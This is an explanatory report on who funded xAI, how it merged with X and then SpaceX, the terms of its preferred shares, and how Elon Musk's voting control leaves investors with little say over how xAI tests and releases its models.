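# Who funded xAI, how it merged with X and then SpaceX, and how Elon Musk's control limits its investors

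## What xAI is and why it needed so much money

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, founded in 2023. It makes Grok, a family of language, image and video models that most people meet as a chatbot, and it runs the social network X, formerly Twitter. Since February 2026 it has belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. Building models like Grok takes halls full of specialised chips and the electricity to run them, and xAI bought both far faster than its own income allowed. Investors and lenders covered the difference.

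### The company and its names

xAI began as X.AI Corp., which was formed in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) from SilverFlume, the state's online business portal. Musk announced the company that July, and it released the first version of Grok in November.

On 28 March 2025 xAI took over X in an exchange of shares, and a new parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp., became the owner of both. SpaceX acquired that parent on 2 February 2026, also for shares. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document of 1 June 2026 that SpaceX had to file before selling shares to the public (from here on, the prospectus). Musk held a majority of the votes in all three companies, so he controlled both sides of each deal. SpaceX shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June 2026, and since then anyone with a brokerage account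 has been able to own a small part of xAI by buying them.

The name changed twice more. In July 2026 the business became SpaceXAI. President Donald Trump then called for a shift from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). On 4 October Musk posted that the unit would be renamed SpaceXSI (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). By the end of that month its legal name was SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. This report calls the business xAI throughout.

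### A benefit corporation for about a year

xAI started out with an unusual legal status. Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, reported that Musk had set it up as a benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding documents. The Decoder quoted the purpose: "a material positive impact on society and the environment". That sounds like a mission somebody drafted for an AI company, but it is Nevada's standard definition of "general public benefit", and every benefit corporation in the state takes it on. It has nothing in it about testing models or deciding when to release them.

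The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* requires directors of a benefit corporation to consider how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community, the environment, the company's short-term and long-term interests, and its ability to achieve its public purpose. Directors need only consider these interests, and don't have to put any of them ahead of the others unless the company has said it will give priority to a specific benefit named in its articles. A board that discussed the dangers of a hasty model release and then went ahead would appear to have complied.

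The company must also give its shareholders an annual report on how it pursued the public benefit and what got in the way, and post the report on its website. The company assesses itself against a standard written by an independent body, and nobody has to audit the result. This is weaker than the rule The Decoder described, which would require an outsider to assess compliance each year. The report is due within 120 days of the end of the financial year, or with the company's other annual report, so if xAI used calendar years, it had to produce at most one or two before it gave up its public benefit status.

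Outsiders could enforce very little of this. The only parties who may sue a Nevada benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose are:

- the company itself
- one of its directors
- a shareholder with at least 2 percent of a class or series of shares
- an owner, or group of owners, with at least 5 percent of a parent company
- anyone else whom the company's own articles or bylaws name.

Grok users, neighbours of xAI's data centres and small shareholders could not sue on this ground unless xAI had chosen to let them, though they keep any claims they have under other laws. A successful claimant gets no damages for the company's failure to create public benefit. A court may make the company repay the claimant's legal costs if it broke the rules without justification. Beyond that, the court could probably only order the company to comply.

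The rules for leaving the status have more force. Two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of shares must approve, and even shares that normally carry no vote get one for this purpose. Investors with slightly more than a third of any single class could therefore have kept xAI a benefit corporation against Musk's wishes. xAI dropped the status by May 2024. If it followed the procedure, at least two-thirds of every class approved the change. That is weak evidence about what the investors wanted, since a founder can own so much of each class that outside investors can't block the change. But it is an early case in which xAI's funders had a legal say over whether the company kept its public commitments.

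xAI made no show of it. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, the news outlet CNBC reported the change the following year from records at the office of Nevada's secretary of state. Until then, outsiders went on describing xAI by its old status. In May 2025, a year after the change, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI next to its rival Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. The timing was awkward for Musk, who in May 2024 was in litigation with OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded, over its departure from its own non-profit mission.

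### What xAI earned and what it spent

SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its "AI segment". It has restated earlier years as if it had always owned both companies, so the figures for 2023 and 2024 include X even though xAI did not yet own it.

| AI segment, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,961 | 2,620 | 3,201 | 818 |
| Research and development expense | 186 | 1,176 | 5,064 | 2,379 |
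| Operating loss | 3,973 | 1,561 | 6,355 | 2,469 |
| Capital spending | 463 | 5,633 | 12,727 | 7,723 |

Most of the revenue comes from advertising on X rather than from selling AI. Advertising made up $1.844 billion of the $3.2 billion in 2025, or 58 percent, according to SpaceX. The rest came from subscriptions to X and Grok, licences to use X's data, and developers who pay to build on Grok. In 2023 and 2024, substantially all of the segment's revenue came from X.

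The 2023 loss includes a non-cash write-down of about $3,775 million on the Twitter brand, which lost book value when Musk renamed the network X. Without that item, the segment lost about $200 million in 2023, which is the better figure to compare with later years. The increase to a $6.4 billion loss in 2025 came almost entirely from the cost of building AI. Research and development expense grew twenty-seven-fold over those two years. It rose by $3.9 billion in 2025 alone, of which $1.7 billion was depreciation on chips, $1.4 billion was data centres and rented cloud computing, and about $0.8 billion was pay and overheads.

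Capital spending, the bottom row, is money for things that last several years, here mainly chips and the buildings that house them. Accountants spread the price over the equipment's useful life, which is five to six years for SpaceX's servers, and call each year's share depreciation. The operating loss includes depreciation on earlier purchases, so adding the two rows together would count some of the money twice.

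A fairer estimate of the cash xAI needed starts with the segment's loss excluding depreciation, pay in shares and restructuring costs, which SpaceX puts at $1.2 billion for 2025. Including capital spending, the AI segment used roughly $14 billion that year, before interest on its debts. In the first three months of 2026 it used $8.3 billion on the same basis, or a little over $90 million a day, while taking in about $9 million a day. The spending bought computing capacity. The electrical power that the segment's installed computing equipment can draw, a common measure of a data centre's size, rose from 0.3 gigawatts in 2024 to 0.8 in 2025 and about 1 gigawatt by the end of March 2026.

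SpaceX could not have paid these bills out of its earnings either. Its profitable segment, built around the Starlink satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, about a third of what the AI segment spent on equipment and buildings. In the first quarter of 2026, the whole company generated $1.0 billion in cash from operations and spent $10.1 billion on capital projects, three-quarters of that on AI. SpaceX put expanding its AI computing infrastructure first among its planned uses for the money from its stock market listing.

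These figures stop at 31 March 2026, and one contract could make later ones considerably different. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). A full year at that rate would be $15 billion, nearly five times the AI segment's revenue in 2025. Large customers could in time provide some of the money that has come from investors, though a company that keeps building at this pace would still need outside funding.

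### Shares, preferences and covenants

A company that needs outside money can sell shares or borrow, and the terms set what the investor or lender gets in return. A small invented company can illustrate the main terms.

Suppose Ada founds a company and keeps 800 ordinary shares, or *common stock*. A fund pays $2 million for 200 new shares of *preferred stock*, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy. The fund now owns a fifth of the company, so the deal values the whole company at $10 million. The fund's shares carry a *liquidation preference* equal to its investment, so if someone buys the company or it shuts down, the fund gets its $2 million back before Ada gets anything.

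If the company sells for only $3 million, the fund takes $2 million and Ada takes $1 million. Without the preference, the fund would receive a fifth of the price, or $600,000. If the company sells for $50 million, the fund does better by converting its preferred shares to common ones and taking a fifth, or $10 million. The preference matters only when the price is below $10 million, the value at which the fund bought in. It protects the fund in a bad sale but gives it no say in how Ada runs the business. For that, the fund has to negotiate other rights when it invests, such as a board seat, regular financial information, or a veto over certain decisions. A stock market listing often ends these arrangements, because preferred shares commonly convert to common stock when a company lists, as SpaceX's did.

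*Share classes* let a company give some shares more votes than others. Say that Ada's 800 shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. After several funding rounds, the company has 4,000 shares, and Ada still has her 800. She owns 20 percent of the company but casts 8,000 of the 11,200 votes, or 71 percent, so she wins every ordinary shareholder vote even if all the other owners oppose her. SpaceX's Class B shares likewise carry ten votes each, and the Class A shares it sells to the public carry one.

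Lenders own no part of the company and normally have no votes, so they protect themselves with *covenants*, which are promises the borrower makes in the loan agreement. Ada's bank might lend her $1 million on condition that her total debts stay below three times her yearly earnings. If she breaks the promise, the bank can demand its money back at once, which is a serious threat to a company short of cash. SpaceX accepted this type of covenant in March 2026 when it borrowed $20 billion, partly to repay older debts of xAI and X. At the end of each quarter, its debt minus most of its cash may not exceed 3.75 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Other covenants in the loan restrict what SpaceX may pledge to other lenders and bar it from transferring Starlink outside the group.

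In principle, a loan covenant or an investor's veto could cover anything the two sides agree on. A fund could make its money conditional on outside testing of each new model, or a bank could require a published safety report. xAI's finances suggest that funders had chances to ask for such terms, because it spent several times what it earned and had to keep raising money from people who were free to refuse. Whether funders had any power after paying depends on the terms they accepted. Which of xAI's funders, if any, can influence how it tests its models and decides to release them?

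## The share sales: how much was raised, at what price and from whom

The buyers of xAI's preferred stock were the first funders who could set conditions. xAI sold five series, A to E, between late 2023 and early 2026, at prices that rose each time from $1.00 a share for Series A to $75.46 for Series E. When xAI took over X in March 2025, xAI's shareholders swapped their old shares for new ones one for one, so prices before and after that date are directly comparable.

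The table below uses the share counts in SpaceX's prospectus. "Money raised" is the number of shares times the price, including shares that went to X and SpaceX, which the prospectus leaves out of its count of outstanding stock. The last column is the liquidation preference on shares held by holders other than X and SpaceX.

| Series | When xAI sold it | Price per share | Shares issued, million | Money raised, $ billion | Liquidation preference, end of 2025, $ billion |
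|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Late 2023 | $1.00 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| B | 2024 (announced in May) | $11.97 | 585 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 2024 (announced in December) | $21.65 | 277 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| D | 2025, after March | $36.56 | 175 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| E | 2025 and early 2026 | $75.46 | 257 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| Total | | | 2,294 | 39.8 | 31.7 |

Almost half of the money came from Series E. At the rate the AI segment used cash in the first three months of 2026, $19.4 billion would last about seven months.

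### Why the announced sums don't match

Several of these figures differ from those in the press, most of all the one for Series A. In December 2023 xAI told the SEC, the US securities regulator, that it was seeking $1 billion and had raised nearly $135 million (Wagner, 2023, *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI*). The $135 million came from four investors, and xAI had a binding agreement for the sale of the rest, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering*. SpaceX's accounts show that xAI had issued 750 million preferred shares for $750 million by 31 December 2023, so the $135 million was the total partway through the sale. Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for shares in private companies, still lists Series A at $134.68 million.

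X held the other 250 million Series A shares, exactly a quarter of the series. Musk had said in November 2023 that X's investors would own 25 percent of xAI, but X's shares were probably a smaller part of the whole company, which also had common shares. The table values X's shares at $1 each, regardless of what X gave for them.

xAI announced $6 billion for Series B, but the prospectus lists 584.9 million shares sold for $7.0 billion, all in 2024. xAI most likely kept selling shares at the same price after the announcement, since private companies often take in a round's money in instalments. Nasdaq Private Market dates the round to 28 June, a month after the announcement, which is weak evidence for this explanation. Series C also seems to have stretched over some weeks. X.AI Corp.'s *Form D* (2024), a notice that companies file with the SEC when they sell shares privately, is dated 5 December,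 eighteen days before xAI announced that round.

Series D is harder to reconcile with the reported figures. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts xAI's July 2025 financing at $10 billion, half of it debt and half a "strategic equity" investment. Series D raised $6.4 billion, including about $2 billion from SpaceX. Neither that total nor the $4.4 billion from other investors matches the $5 billion in equity that Sacra reports. Some of the shares may have belonged to a later sale at the same price.

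In January 2026 xAI (2026) announced that it had completed Series E at $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. It did not say how much was debt and how much was equity, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), but the accounts show that nearly all of it was equity. Series E stood at $13.5 billion at the end of 2025. Early in 2026, investors bought another 78 million preferred shares for $5.9 billion, bringing the total to $19.4 billion. They paid just under $75.46 a share, as one would expect for Series E after the costs of the sale. xAI had authorised 265 million Series E shares, enough to raise $20 billion if it sold every one.

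Asplund, in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, gives a slightly higher outside estimate of the total, about $42 billion. The headline figures ($0.1 billion, $6 billion, $6 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion) add up to the same number, but that sum includes $5 billion that xAI borrowed in July 2025. Shares alone brought in roughly $40 billion.

### Who bought the shares

xAI published investor lists for three of the five rounds. The fullest came with Series C, when xAI (2024) named twelve financial investors and two chip makers. Sorted by type, the three lists look like this:

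| Type of investor | Series B | Series C | Series E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture firms | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Vy Capital | Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, Sequoia Capital, Vy Capital | None named |
| Asset managers and banks | Fidelity | BlackRock, Fidelity, Morgan Stanley | Baron Capital, Fidelity, StepStone |
| Gulf state funds and Saudi investors | Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, Kingdom Holding | Kingdom Holding, MGX, Oman Investment Authority, Qatar Investment Authority | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority |
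| Suppliers | None named | AMD, Nvidia | Cisco, Nvidia |
| Investors close to Musk | Valor Equity Partners | Valor Equity Partners | Valor Equity Partners |

Fidelity and Valor are the only names in all three columns. The last column includes none of the big Silicon Valley venture firms, but they may still have invested, because each list ends with some version of "amongst others". Sacra counts Tesla among the Series E buyers, for example, though xAI's announcement doesn't mention it. SpaceX is the only Series D holder that the prospectus identifies.

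The group includes conventional investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, which back hundreds of start-ups, and Fidelity and BlackRock, which manage the savings of millions of people. Many of the investors already had money with Musk. The Series B investors had previously backed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024), which described several of them as among his most loyal backers. They invested again after seeing how he ran that company. Investors who disliked the way he made decisions would more likely have stayed away than tried to change it by contract.

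### What a preferred share gave its holder

The rights that came with xAI's preferred stock were mostly about money:

- **Dividends.** Each series had a claim to 5 percent of its purchase price a year before common shareholders got anything, but only if the board declared a dividend. Missed years did not accumulate. Through the end of 2025 the board had declared none.
- **Repayment.** Each series had a liquidation preference equal to its purchase price.
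- **Conversion.** Holders could turn their shares into common stock whenever they liked. If xAI later sold new shares too cheaply, the conversion terms could improve, so that earlier investors got more common shares for each preferred one.
- **Votes.** Preferred holders voted alongside common shareholders. A share of Series B, C, D or E had one vote for each common share it could convert into. A share of Series A had ten.

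The prospectus lists no right for any series of shares to appoint a director or veto the company's decisions. None of these terms concerns testing or releasing a model.

The extra votes for Series A gave its holders most of the preferred stock's votes. At the end of 2025, investors outside the group held 750 million Series A shares, with 7.5 billion votes. Series B to E together had about 1.2 billion, so the Series A holders could have outvoted all the later investors by more than six to one, not counting the common stock. The buyers of those four later series, who included Sequoia and the Qatar Investment Authority, had put in $30.9 billion, or 98 percent of the money behind the outstanding preferred stock, and had 13 percent of its votes. A Series A buyer had paid ten cents per vote and a Series E buyer $75.46.

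Series B investors bought roughly 28 percent of xAI but had only between 5 and 6 percent of the votes among the preferred shares. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk valued xAI at $18 billion before the investment. At $11.97 a share, this implies about 1.5 billion existing shares, from which the 28 percent is calculated.

Even the repayment right may have depended on Series A holders. All the preferred stock would convert to common stock, and lose that right, if holders of a required percentage of the preferred votes agreed in writing. The prospectus doesn't give the percentage. If votes from all the series were counted together, Series A holders could have met a threshold of two-thirds, or even 80 percent, without any votes from the investors who had supplied most of the money. xAI's articles may have included protections against this that the prospectus summary leaves out.

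### Who held Series A

Musk controlled X, so he could in effect vote its quarter of the series. It is less clear who owned the other 750 million shares, because xAI did not have to publish its shareholder register. Four investors bought about the first $135 million of shares, but xAI's filing did not name them.

Later figures suggest that Musk held many of the Series A shares. In February 2026 the 750 million shares became about 537 million high-vote SpaceX shares, adjusted for a later stock split. On 1 May 2026 everyone other than Musk held only about 384 million high-vote SpaceX shares, and some of those belonged to SpaceX executives and early SpaceX investors who didn't need xAI stock to get them. So at least 150 million of the 537 million, more than a quarter, seem to have gone to Musk. That minimum would be smaller if other Series A holders sold or converted some of their shares in those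 three months, because high-vote shares become ordinary ones when sold. Still, Musk had a majority of all the votes in xAI, and so many of those votes were attached to Series A that it would have been odd for him to leave most of the series to others.

This also makes the two-thirds vote required to give up benefit corporation status look less like a veto for xAI's funders. xAI had dropped the status by May 2024 and did not announce Series B until 26 May. Unless some Series B investors already had their shares, holders of Series A shares were the only preferred shareholders who could vote. Musk controlled 25 percent of Series A through X and needed another 42 percent, part of which he probably owned himself. Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Fidelity most likely had no say as shareholders. They could have made keeping the status a condition of investing, but if any of them tried, xAI dropped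 it anyway.

### Board seats and other usual terms

A venture firm that leads a funding round commonly asks for a seat on the board, or for an *observer*, who attends board meetings and reads the papers but can't vote. It may also want the right to buy into later rounds and a veto over a few decisions that could damage its investment, such as selling the company or creating new shares that rank ahead of its own. Fund managers like Fidelity tend to ask for less. They hold small stakes in many companies and mainly want enough information to value the shares and a way to sell them eventually. A board seat can be a problem for them, because a director learns confidential information that restricts when the fund may trade.

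These standard vetoes protect the investor's money but would not let an investor delay or block a model's release. A director or observer is more useful for safety. Directors can ask whether testing is finished, demand the results and vote on who runs the company, and an observer at least hears the answers. Anthropic gave investors from its Series C onwards the right to elect one director, and in May 2024 its board included Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital.

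Musk has accepted a board observer at another of his companies. Randy Glein, a co-founder of the venture firm DFJ Growth, was an observer on SpaceX's board from 2009 until he became a director in February 2026, according to Stockopedia's *Factbox*. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) listed Musk as xAI's only director. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's personal fortune, was the company secretary. Fortune also listed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser to xAI, but advisers have no vote on a board.

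That list predates all of the big funding rounds, so an investor could have joined the board later. No venture firm or asset manager is known to have had a board seat or an observer at xAI. The evidence is weaker for observers than for seats, because a private company has little reason to disclose its board observers.

An investor acting alone probably could not have won a say over model releases. xAI badly needed the money, but investors were competing with one another to provide it. Series E raised $5 billion more than its target, and other investors were apparently willing to do without such a say. Losing one fund would have done xAI little harm. Several of the largest investors would have had to act together to put the round at risk, and there is no sign that any group of them tried.

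### What the public record leaves out

The size of most investments is unknown. xAI gave no individual amounts for Series E, and its announcements of Series B and C give only totals and names. For Series E, Sacra reports about $2 billion from Tesla and $3 billion from Humain, a Saudi AI company, while Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had planned to invest up to $2 billion. Even if all three figures are right, it is not known how investors split some $12 billion of the round. Fidelity, the one conventional investor listed in all three rounds, could have been among the largest funders or a fairly minor one.

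Apart from directors and senior executives, SpaceX's prospectus names only shareholders with more than 5 percent of a class of voting stock. An investor who had bought all of Series C for $6 billion and owned nothing else would have ended up with about 2.9 percent of SpaceX's Class A shares, too little to be named.

The public record may also leave out *side letters*, private agreements that give one shareholder rights the others don't have. Large investors often sign them, and a private company need not publish them. A fund could have used one to get safety reports from xAI without anyone outside knowing, but there is no evidence that any did. If the agreement depended on holding xAI shares, it might have lapsed when SpaceX acquired the company.

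Some people who put money behind xAI never became its shareholders. Republic, an online investment platform, offered a stake through two special-purpose vehicles, in this case companies set up only to hold one investment. Republic's customers would buy into the second vehicle, which would buy into the first. Each layer charged a fee of 10 percent, and Republic calculated that its customers were in effect paying a price that valued xAI at about $286 billion, compared with the $230 billion that Sacra gives for Series E. Buyers in a chain like this own part of a vehicle, and the vehicle's manager deals with the company. They took on the risk of investing in xAI at a higher price than Fidelity paid, and did not get the one vote per share that Fidelity got.

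## Investors close to Musk: Valor, SpaceX and Tesla

The terms of xAI's preferred stock gave investors very little say, but an investor whom Musk trusts might not need a contract. A private conversation could be enough. Press reports call such people friends or loyalists, which is hard to check, so it is safer to define the group by facts. An investor counts as close to Musk if it is:

- a company that Musk runs
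- a fund whose head sits on the board of a Musk company
- a fund that has backed several Musk companies.

Musk runs SpaceX and Tesla, and he also ran X, which held a quarter of Series A. Valor Equity Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, has invested in nearly all of Musk's companies, and its founder is a SpaceX director.

Many more investors would count as close to Musk if the test were backing two of his companies. Vy Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity and Prince Alwaleed would all qualify, since they backed his purchase of Twitter as well as xAI. But Fidelity has money in so many companies that it could fall out with Musk without serious harm. Valor has far more at stake, so it better shows what an investor gains from being close to him. Some other SpaceX directors also run funds, including Luke Nosek of Gigafund and Randy Glein of DFJ Growth, but neither firm appears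 on xAI's published lists of investors.

### Valor Equity Partners

Antonio Gracias founded Valor in 2001 and still runs it. He joined SpaceX's board in October 2010. He also sat on Tesla's board from 2007 to 2021, including eight years as lead independent director, a role meant to give a board some leadership separate from the chief executive. In May 2026 he joined the boards of Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, and The Boring Company, Musk's tunneling company.

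By about April 2025 Valor had invested $1.15 billion in xAI and $3.2 billion in SpaceX, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. On 1 May 2026, thirty entities connected to Valor and Gracias held 503,414,530 Class A shares in SpaceX.

*Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) described Valor's stake as roughly 7.3 percent of SpaceX, but that figure covered only Class A shares. Including Class B, Valor had 4.0 percent of the company, in line with the figure in Bloomberg Law's *Gracias' Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). Valor had about 0.8 percent of the votes, while Musk had 85 percent. At the listing price of $135 a share, Valor's stake was worth $68 billion.

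Two of the thirty entities, VSV II XAI Holdings and VG AI Holdings, have AI in their names. Together they held about 2 million SpaceX shares, or 0.4 percent of Valor's total, so most of the shares that came from xAI were probably in Valor's other funds. If Valor spent the whole $1.15 billion at the Series B price, it would have received about 69 million SpaceX shares for its xAI stock, adjusted for the later split. At the Series C price, it would have received 38 million. xAI would then account for 8 to 14 percent of Valor's SpaceX shares, not counting any xAI stock Valor bought in later rounds, so Gracias had much more at stake in SpaceX's original business than in xAI.

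SpaceX's prospectus also lists Gracias as a member of the board's compensation and nominating committee, along with Nosek and Ira Ehrenpreis, a venture capitalist who is also a Tesla director. The committee reviews executives' pay and recommends candidates for the board. A seat on it is probably the most useful position that any xAI investor holds, because the committee could in principle propose a bonus that depends on safety testing, or a director who knows how to evaluate AI models.

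However, Gracias's position depends on Musk. Holders of Class B shares elect five of SpaceX's eight directors, including Gracias. Musk controls about 94 percent of Class B, so he can remove Gracias without anyone else's vote. SpaceX doesn't count Gracias among its independent directors. Nasdaq's rules would normally keep such a director off this committee, but controlled companies are exempt. Valor leases chips to xAI under contracts worth about $20 billion, which makes it a large creditor as well as a shareholder.

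### SpaceX's $2 billion investment

In 2025, SpaceX bought nearly a third of the Series D, about 54.9 million shares at $36.56 each, for $2.0 billion. SpaceX had little business reason to invest. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it used Grok only for some customer support at Starlink.

It is unclear who approved the purchase. Musk was a director and officer of both companies, so he had a conflict of interest. So did Gracias, whose firm already owned xAI shares. Three other outside directors who were on SpaceX's board at the time of its listing had also been there in 2025:

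- Nosek, who worked with Musk at PayPal
- Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist and former Tesla director
- Donald Harrison, an executive at Google, which competes with xAI.

The Wall Street Journal's article also described Musk's brother Kimbal as a SpaceX director that spring. If Musk and Gracias both stood aside, a small group would have made the decision, and most of its members had long-standing ties to Musk.

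SpaceX had few formal safeguards for a deal of this kind. It did not plan an audit committee, or a written policy for that committee to review transactions with insiders, until its stock market listing a year later. Because Musk had most of the votes, a shareholder vote could have been a real check only if SpaceX had excluded his shares.

SpaceX seems to have paid a fair price for its xAI shares. Other investors bought 120 million Series D shares on the same terms, and xAI's share price had doubled by the next round. SpaceX cancelled its shares when it bought the rest of xAI in February 2026, so it never sold them at a profit.

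An independent company investing $2 billion could have asked for a board seat or regular reports on model testing. SpaceX had little use for either, since Musk, its chief executive, already ran xAI and could see any test result. He would have been responsible for both meeting and enforcing any safety condition in the deal.

### Tesla's vote and its investment

Investing in xAI was slower for Tesla because it has public shareholders and Musk doesn't have a majority of the votes. In July 2024 he polled X users on whether Tesla should invest $5 billion in xAI, adding that the board and shareholders would both have to approve. A year later, after news of SpaceX's investment came out, he said Tesla's shareholders would vote on investing in xAI. He wrote that if it had been up to him, Tesla would have invested "long ago" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Says Tesla Shareholders Will Vote on xAI Investment*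 (2025)).

On 6 November 2025, Tesla's annual meeting voted on a shareholder proposal listed by Boardroom Alpha, which tracks shareholder meetings, as "board authorization of an investment in xAI". The vote was advisory, so the board could ignore the result. The board made no recommendation, citing Musk's position at both companies. According to Sherwood News, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, had recently said that the directors had not looked at xAI's finances or done the checks they would need before investing.

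Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) reported that shareholders cast 1.06 billion votes for the proposal that Tesla invest in xAI and 916.3 million against. Holders of another 473 million shares abstained, more than twice as many as on any other item that day. Tesla's bylaws treat abstentions as votes against, so the proposal got 43 percent of the total and failed by about 165 million votes. Tesla noted the high number of abstentions and said it would "examine next steps."

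Outside shareholders were probably less supportive than the overall vote. The yes votes outnumbered the no votes by about 144 million. Musk owned roughly a fifth of Tesla at the time. Part of that may have been stock options, which carry no votes, but he still had far more than 144 million shares. If he voted them in favour, most of the other shareholders who took a side voted no.

Although the proposal had failed, Tesla agreed on 16 January 2026, ten weeks after the meeting, to buy about $2 billion of Series E shares. It disclosed the purchase later that month in its quarterly report to shareholders. Teslarati, a news site that covers Musk's companies, wrongly reported that the investment followed shareholder approval. Tesla signed after xAI had announced the round, which may be why the announcement didn't name Tesla among the buyers.

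The vote did not bind the board, so it was within its rights. A director could also argue that more shareholders had voted yes than no, and that many of those who abstained didn't know enough about xAI to decide. But the directors had done no checks ten weeks before they committed $2 billion, and two of those weeks fell during the Christmas holidays.

SpaceX bought xAI seventeen days after Tesla agreed to invest in it. Tesla's investment became 18,990,195 Class A shares in SpaceX, exactly the number that $2 billion of xAI Series E stock at $75.46 a share would convert into. Tesla therefore paid the same price as the other Series E investors. At SpaceX's listing price the stake was worth $2.56 billion, a gain of 28 percent in five months. It makes up 0.15 percent of SpaceX and carries about 0.03 percent of the votes.

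Tesla also had influence as a supplier. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from it in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026. A supplier that large could in theory make demands of xAI, but Tesla would have to be willing to do so, and Musk is its chief executive.

### The lawsuit over xAI

In June 2024, well before the vote, the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and other Tesla shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. They argued that Musk had founded a competitor to Tesla and moved talent and resources to it with the board's evident approval (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024)). This was a *derivative suit*, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. Any damages normally go to the company rather than to the shareholders who sued.

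The court combined the suit with others about Musk's share sales and his purchase of Twitter. Musk and the other directors asked the court to dismiss the claims, which they called "a laundry list of disagreements", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025). They also pointed to how well Tesla's shares had done.

On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the cases because Tesla's shareholders had approved a bylaw that sends derivative suits to Texas courts, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026) reported. Tesla had moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. David said that she would not second-guess the shareholders' choice of court, and she did not rule on whether xAI had harmed Tesla.

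The investors appealed to Delaware's highest court on 13 May (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026), and it is unclear whether the court has ruled. If they lose, they can try again in Texas, where companies may restrict derivative suits.

A win for the shareholders would be unlikely to change how xAI tests its models. They allege that xAI took things that belonged to Tesla, and the natural remedy is for Musk or the directors to pay Tesla back. The threat of such a suit could make directors more careful about the next deal between two of Musk's companies, but it gives them no reason to ask about model safety.

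### Can a repeat backer influence Musk?

People who have funded Musk for decades may be able to tell him things he would not accept from anyone else. Gracias is the most likely to have that influence. The two men have known each other for about 25 years, take holidays together and, Gracias said in a deposition, usually talk business when they socialise. In 2008, when Musk had run out of money, Gracias lent him $1 million. Schleifer reports in *It pays to be Elon Musk’s friend as SpaceX goes public* that Musk later told an audience in Chicago he didn't think SpaceX and Tesla would have survived without Gracias's help.

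Musk has kept asking Gracias for that help. Peterson's *How Antonio Gracias Became the Most Hardcore of Elon Musk's Loyalists* reported that Musk turned to him in early 2023, when the interest on Twitter's $13 billion of loans became a burden. If Gracias wanted xAI to delay a release until it had finished testing, he could raise it directly with Musk, which hardly any other shareholder could do.

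All this shows that Musk listens to Gracias, but not that Gracias has ever talked him out of anything. In the well-documented cases, Gracias helped Musk do what he already wanted to do. Gracias helped raise the money for Twitter, then helped cut its payroll by 80 percent, and later worked with Musk to cut federal spending.

Lawsuits have made public some of the private messages between Musk and his friends, and these show enthusiasm rather than doubt. "I am 100 per cent with you Elon," Gracias wrote during the Twitter purchase. But these are only a few texts about one deal, and Gracias may have been blunter in person, where disagreement would leave no record.

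Gracias has strong financial reasons not to cause trouble for Musk. In the main funds that invested in SpaceX, Valor keeps 20 percent of its clients' profits and Gracias takes about half of that, so he earns about $100 million from every $1 billion of profit. When a lawyer asked whether he had made "dynastic or generational wealth" because of Musk, he agreed. Valor reports more than $55 billion under management. Its SpaceX shares alone were worth more than that at the listing price, so most of the money it manages is probably in one company that Musk controls.

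Gracias has also made money from his access to shares that other people couldn't get. In 2025 Valor offered wealthy investors a partnership holding $750 million of SpaceX stock and $250 million of xAI stock. Valor charged them 1 percent a year, plus a fifth of the profits if SpaceX's shares rose by more than 8 percent annually. UBS, which is also a private banker to Musk, found the buyers and took a share of the fees.

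Nosek's Gigafund has run a similar business with about $1 billion of SpaceX shares. Such businesses need stock, and Musk's circle controlled the supply. According to the Wall Street Journal, investors got into deals through Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, through SpaceX's finance chief, or by texting Musk himself. SpaceX objected when large holders tried to sell to buyers it hadn't approved. An investor who annoyed Musk risked losing access to the next round for both himself and his paying clients.

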